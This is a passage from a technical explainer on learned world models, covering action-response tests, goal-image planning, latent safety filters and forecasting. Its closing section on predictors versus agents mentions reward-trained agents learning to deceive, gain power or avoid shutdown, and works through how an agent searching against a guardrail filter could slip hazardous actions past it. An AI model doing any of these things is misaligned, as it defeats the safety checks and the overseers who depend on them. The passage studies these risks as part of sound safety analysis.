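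One can test the model without a planner by having it predict the outcomes of several actions from the same start state. In Pong, for example, one could save the emulator's state just before the ball arrives, run "up", "down" and "stay" from that point, and check whether the model correctly predicts how the paddle's position differs between the runs and which runs return the ball. This requires going back to the same state, which a simulator or emulator can do but a physical robot usually can't.

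An easier check needs only recordings. If shuffling the actions between episodes doesn't raise the prediction error, the model is ignoring the actions. A model can still pass this check and predict the effects of actions incorrectly. All five models in the study by Min and colleagues passed. Dreamer 3's one-step error on PushT rose by 34% with shuffled actions, the smallest increase of the five, but its predicted differences between actions were mostly wrong five steps ahead.

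### People playing inside the model

A person can also replace the planner. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 this way on 16 Minecraft tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace. The model started from a single image. A player tried to complete the task with mouse and keyboard while the model generated every frame in response.

| World model | Memory | Tasks completed |
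|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 s | 14 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 1.6 s | 5 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 1.6 s | 0 of 16 |
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 s | 0 of 16 |

MineWorld, another earlier model, was left out because it generates only two frames a second, which is too slow for playing. The large version of Oasis could place torches and open a door. But when the player began building a wall, the model soon filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built, which is a response error even if each frame looks like ordinary Minecraft.

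With 16 tasks, the gap between 14 and 5 is too large to put down to luck. It is good evidence that Dreamer 4 responds correctly to a wide range of actions. The test also lets the player try things in response to what the model has just generated, which a recording doesn't allow. But it is lenient in one way, because a player can see mistakes as they happen and work around them, for example by placing a block again if it disappears. Completing a task inside the model therefore doesn't mean that the same key presses would complete it in the real game. Dreamer 4's developers also chose the tasks and ran the test themselves.

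Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on robot recordings, and people steered the simulated robot inside the model to pick up objects, move a towel and flip a bowl. The researchers describe the physics as accurate but give no success counts for these trials.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| How closely do the predictions match a recording? | Open-loop error on held-out episodes |
| Does the model use the actions at all? | Shuffle the actions and see whether the error rises |
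| Does it predict the differences between actions? | Run several action sequences from one restored state |
| Does it recognise the best available plan? | Execute the planner's candidates and compare the rankings |
| Is the prediction or the goal measure at fault? | Rank the same candidates by their real outcomes |
| Do the model and planner succeed together? | Closed-loop success, with and without replanning |
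| Does the model respond sensibly to a person's choices? | Human play on a fixed list of tasks |

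## What a world model without its own policy is used for

A frozen world model predicts what will follow from an action, but something else has to propose the action. Researchers have used planners with a goal, separately trained robot policies and human operators to propose actions. They have also used such models to answer questions about the future without choosing an action.

### Planning towards a picture of the goal

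PlaNet's planner adds up predicted rewards, which a model trained on recordings without rewards can't provide. A picture of the desired outcome can replace them. The encoder f turns the goal image o_g into a code, the model rolls out each candidate action sequence, and the planner chooses the sequence whose final predicted code is closest to the goal's:

a* = argmin ‖ ẑ_{H+1} − f(o_g) ‖².

*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) gives this formula for LeWorldModel, with a horizon H of five blocks of five actions each. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) points out that the user can set a new task by supplying another image, without training a new reward predictor. But the method works only if a smaller distance means progress toward the goal. In a maze, a spot separated from the goal by a wall may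 look almost like the goal even though the path between them is long.

An RSSM is harder to use this way. Its encoder needs the memory h as well as the image, and a single goal image has no history from which to compute h. One could repeat the goal image for several steps, as if nothing were moving, or compare only z, but both are makeshift. LeWorldModel avoids the problem by computing its code from one image. That code leaves out velocity, a weakness that *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) examines in joint-embedding models. The paper notes that its theorem doesn't apply to models with a recurrent state like h.

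*Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares joint-embedding models that share a planner with policies that take a goal as input. The table shows the percentage of goals reached, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | TwoRoom | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy (GCBC) | 100 | 74 | 78 |
| Offline reinforcement learning (GCIQL) | 100 | 24 | 62 |
| Offline reinforcement learning (GCIVL) | 100 | 40 | 52 |
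| PLDM with planner | 95 | 74 | 66 |
| DINO-WM with planner | 100 | 75 | 82 |
| LeWorldModel with planner | 86 | 92 | 66 |
| Fork-JEPA with planner | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Fork-JEPA, the paper's own model, learns from the outcomes of different actions taken from the same state. With 50 test episodes, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but planning with a model can clearly match or beat a trained policy on these tasks.

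The table contains no RSSM, and direct comparisons are rare. The closest comparison is in the study of TC-WM by Fu and colleagues, where Dreamer 3 did not consistently beat DINO-WM on the robot-arm tasks. Dreamer 3 also predicted the differences between actions poorly on PushT. These results suggest that an RSSM is not the best choice for planning to a goal image, but two studies are limited evidence.

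A possible reason is that image reconstruction shapes the RSSM's codes. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) trained the same network to predict either future codes or future observations. The advantage of predicting codes grew as the observations became noisier and the goals took more planning decisions to reach. The result applies only partly to an RSSM, which reconstructs observations in training but plans in latent space.

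Planning without a policy can also be slower and less successful. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trained a joint-embedding model and a policy together on the same recordings. The policy proposes action sequences, which the system improves using the model. Over ten simulated tasks, LeWAM reached 93.5% of its goals, while LeWorldModel with a CEM planner reached 50.9%. The gap was largest on the Transport task, at 83.3% to 2.8%. LeWAM also planned 32 times as fast, because its search started from plausible actions instead of random ones. The two systems also use different encoders and search methods, so the policy may not explain the whole gap.

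### Choosing among another system's actions

A world model can also improve the behaviour of a policy that someone else trained, without changing the policy. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) does this with π₀, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its world model is a transformer, not an RSSM, and predicts the features of a pretrained vision network. It learned from about 100,000 recordings of robots and human hands.

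For each decision, π₀ generates five sequences of ten actions, and the system adds eight simple movements, such as moving up or closing the gripper. The world model predicts the outcome of all 13, and a decoder turns the predictions into images. Another pretrained network then estimates how much progress each sequence makes toward completing the instruction, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score.

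The robot had to pick up four kinds of unfamiliar object and put them in a container, with 20 attempts for each.

| Method | Successes in 80 attempts |
|---|---|
| π₀ alone | 19 |
| Best of five proposals from π₀ | 34 |
| Best of the eight simple movements | 0 |
| Random choice from all 13 candidates | 0 |
| Best of all 13 candidates | 53 |

Choosing at random from the same candidates as the full system never succeeded, so the ranking matters. The experiment doesn't separate the world model's contribution from that of the scoring network. In another test, the scores for imagined sequences correlated at 0.66 with the scores for videos of what really happened, so the predictions preserved much, but far from all, of the ranking. In scenes with several objects, the robot went for the one named in the instruction in 45 of 80 attempts, up from 31.

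Each decision took about 13 seconds, or one second per candidate, which is too slow for many tasks. Cui and colleagues say that evaluating the candidates in parallel could make decisions much faster. Ranking the candidates also doesn't help if all 13 are bad.

A model can also learn to rank without predicting images or their features accurately. Wang, Gao and Shen (2026), in *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models*, trained a model for mobile robots that scores how well an action sequence fits a goal image. A recording shows the result of only one sequence, so they borrow others from different recordings and compute where each would take the robot. The target score is

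C = −ln(d + ε),

where d is the distance from the position the robot really reached and ε is a small constant. Ignoring ε, a sequence that ends 0.1 metres away gets 2.3 and one that ends a metre away gets 0.

The trained model can choose among candidate routes. It can also label video that has no recorded actions by picking the action sequence that best connects two frames. A new policy then learns from these labels and improves inside the frozen model. Wang and colleagues report better navigation than earlier methods on three robot datasets and in real environments. The target score is weak because its distance is calculated from the intended movements, so a borrowed sequence that would drive the robot into a wall still gets a high score if it would otherwise have ended near the goal.

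### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter lets another system act freely until an action would make a failure unavoidable. The engineers need recordings with labels that mark failures, such as a spilled drink or a fallen block. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter on an RSSM. They trained a small network ℓ that outputs a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures. A second network learns the value

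V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max_a E[ V(z′) ] },

where z′ is the model's prediction after action a. V is the worst value of ℓ that the robot will meet if it does its best to stay safe.

Suppose a tilted glass has ℓ = 0.6 because nothing has spilled yet. Pulling harder leads to a state with V = −0.4, and setting the glass down leads to one with V = 0.3. The glass has V = min(0.6, 0.3) = 0.3, so the spill can still be avoided. If setting it down were impossible, V would be −0.4, and the spill would be unavoidable even though nothing had spilled yet. The filter predicts one step ahead before each action, and if V falls below a threshold, a fallback policy takes over and chooses the safest action.

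This use still involves a policy, the fallback. It learns inside the frozen model, much as Dreamer's actor does, with 25-step rollouts in the first test. Its only objective is safety, so the same filter can work with any system that performs the task.

The first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. The RSSM learned from 2,000 recordings of random steering, without a task policy. Because the true physics is simple, Nakamura and colleagues could calculate which situations were safe. The safety filter misclassified 0.3% of all situations as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its fallback policy avoided a crash from 240 of 250 starting positions where a crash was avoidable. A version that received the car's true position and used the true physics did so from 246.

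When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter became too cautious. It classified situations as unsafe when a right turn was the only way to avoid a crash, because the model had never learned that the car could turn right.

In a harder simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours. A Dreamer 3 policy failed in 18 of 50 runs without the filter and 10 of 50 with it. With so few runs, some of the improvement may be luck. Most of the RSSM's training data also came from the same policy, so the test doesn't show how a model trained on independent data would perform.

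Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot that lifts an open bag of sweets, using DINO-WM instead of an RSSM. With a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations, the filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 runs to four. It still worked when the bag had a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills with two of three bags from another brand, whose bags were stiffer and held different sweets.

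The filter can only prevent failures that the model predicts, and a wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the model's training data had no recordings of a car entering one forbidden area. When the imagined car drove in, the model predicted that the car would suddenly appear somewhere safe.

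To catch such errors, they treat unfamiliar transitions as failures too. Like Plan2Explore, they detect these by how much the members of an ensemble disagree, but they first subtract the randomness that each member predicts. Judging the transition and not just the state it leads to matters because the model's wrong predictions tend to look like ordinary situations. In a test where the recordings contained no failures, this method recognised 95% of the unsafe situations, while a method that only checked whether the predicted state looked familiar recognised 56%.

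The attractor effect causes the same difficulty in long RSSM rollouts, where disagreement soon fades. V partly compensates because it keeps the worst value from the whole rollout. High disagreement early on therefore still affects V after it fades, but V can't help if disagreement never rises.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 starts of another simulated block task, with a model trained on 3,000 recordings from a Dreamer 3 policy.

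| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar transitions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The method halved the failure rate, but it overrode more than a third of the actions, and one attempt in five still failed. Its threshold limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions by mistake, but not how often it misses a danger, and the model can mispredict even a familiar transition.

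A different kind of threshold does limit missed dangers. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sets its threshold using recorded hazards kept out of training, so that the filter has at most a 2% chance of accepting a new hazard of the same kind. The paper uses a joint-embedding model to steer a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the camera images but was missing from the model's latent state.

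The filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards, which met its target, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Because it could not locate the block, it also rejected many safe actions, and the planner reached only 39% of its goals, down from 72% without a filter. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training did not help. With a separate encoder trained only on those labels, the planner again reached 72% of its goals, and the filter accepted 2.9% of the block hazards. The best latent state for prediction may therefore be a poor one for safety, as with the small ball that a reconstruction loss ignores.

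Other work makes filters more flexible. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of what the robot should avoid. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares predictions with real observations while the robot runs and corrects the safety value for the model's errors.

### Getting answers without choosing an action

A user may want only a forecast, such as the chance that a planned sequence of moves in Pong wins the point. The estimate is the share of the model's rollouts that win it. A small readout network can detect the win from the latent state, just as ℓ detects failures, or a person can look for it in the decoded images.

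A world model's answer to a question is only as reliable as its calibration, and each new kind of question needs either a readout trained on labels for it or a person to inspect the predicted images. People can't read the learned rules from an RSSM. They need a model written in a form that people or programs can read.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) tested how far such a model can replace trial and error. Its "readable world model" is the source code of the simulated environment, not something extracted from a learned network. A coding agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, read the code and wrote a program to choose the actions. Codex could test and revise the program, but the finished program ran without the language model and received the same observations as the reinforcement-learning agents.

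These programs solved all four grid-world navigation tasks in every test episode. In one, which requires finding a key and opening a door, the coding agent needed 1,789 steps of experience to reach an 80% success rate, while Dreamer 3 needed 400,000. On six tasks that require following written instructions, the coding agent wrote programs with a 100% success rate without any demonstrations or test runs.

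The programs did worse where precise movement matters. Dreamer 3 scored higher than they did on a two-legged walking robot. On nine locomotion tasks with fixed recordings, the programs averaged 59.9, while the best conventional method averaged 80.6. A good gait is hard to write down even when the exact equations of motion are known. The approach also needs the environment's source code, which doesn't exist for a real kitchen or road. An RSSM is useful in those cases, where recordings are the only source of information.

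### Is a predictor safer than an agent?

Some researchers propose using powerful AI only for prediction, for safety reasons. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a design called Scientist AI. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would not pursue goals in the world.

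One argument for training a predictor without a policy is that an agent trained to earn reward or approval may learn to deceive people, gain power or avoid shutdown if doing so helps it succeed. A system trained only to explain observations has no such reward to protect. The predictor is also meant to keep several theories when more than one fits the data, so that it reports uncertainty instead of confidently choosing one. More computation should then bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities, whereas more optimisation can help an agent find new ways to exploit a badly chosen goal. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

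The latent safety filters are a small working version of that guardrail. They show that a learned predictor can prevent some of another system's failures. But they can't test the claim about incentives, because an RSSM that predicts blocks or a car has no representation of the people using it and couldn't try to deceive them, whatever its training objective. We don't know whether a far more capable predictor would remain free of goals. Richens, Everitt and Abel proved that capable agents must have learned a world model, but their theorem doesn't establish whether a capable world model must contain an agent.

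The most practical objection is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent, so removing the actor from Dreamer doesn't make its world model safe regardless of who uses it. PlaNet has no policy network, but its short search loop makes it an agent. A user who specifies the goal with images doesn't need a reward function either.

A defender can reply that the goal in such a loop is at least explicit. Someone chose it, and others can inspect or remove it much more easily than a goal that a policy network has learned. But safety then depends on who can use the model and what they connect it to. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly argues that a safety analysis has to trace predictions to the decisions they influence.

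A predictor can also make errors because of how people or agents collected its data. The car model whose data had no right turns was too pessimistic, and the one whose data had no recordings of a forbidden area was too optimistic. A Pong model that omits the ball can attribute the results of a player's skill to the moves themselves. Scientist AI is meant to address this by looking for causes and keeping rival theories, but it may not be able to learn an action's effect from data in which that action never varies. A powerful system's recordings would include a great deal of behaviour by people and AI agents, and predicting that behaviour well would require modelling their goals.

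A guardrail is also less reliable if the system it checks is searching for a way past it. Suppose a filter accepts 2% of hazardous actions and an agent proposes 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. An agent that learns which mistakes the filter makes could succeed more often. The guarantee in the maze study covers hazards like those in its random recordings, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to actions chosen by a planner for future work.

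Forecasts can also change what they predict. If customers believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast avoids this particular loop, but such a forecast is less useful to someone who has to act on it. The control models described here don't face this problem, because their predictions reach only a planner, a policy or a filter.

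Finally, users may want an agent because it works better. LeWAM reached nearly twice as many goals as LeWorldModel with a planner and planned much faster. If powerful systems show a similar gap, companies will have a strong reason to add a policy to any predictor. Keeping a system a pure predictor would then take rules or agreements as well as a suitable design.
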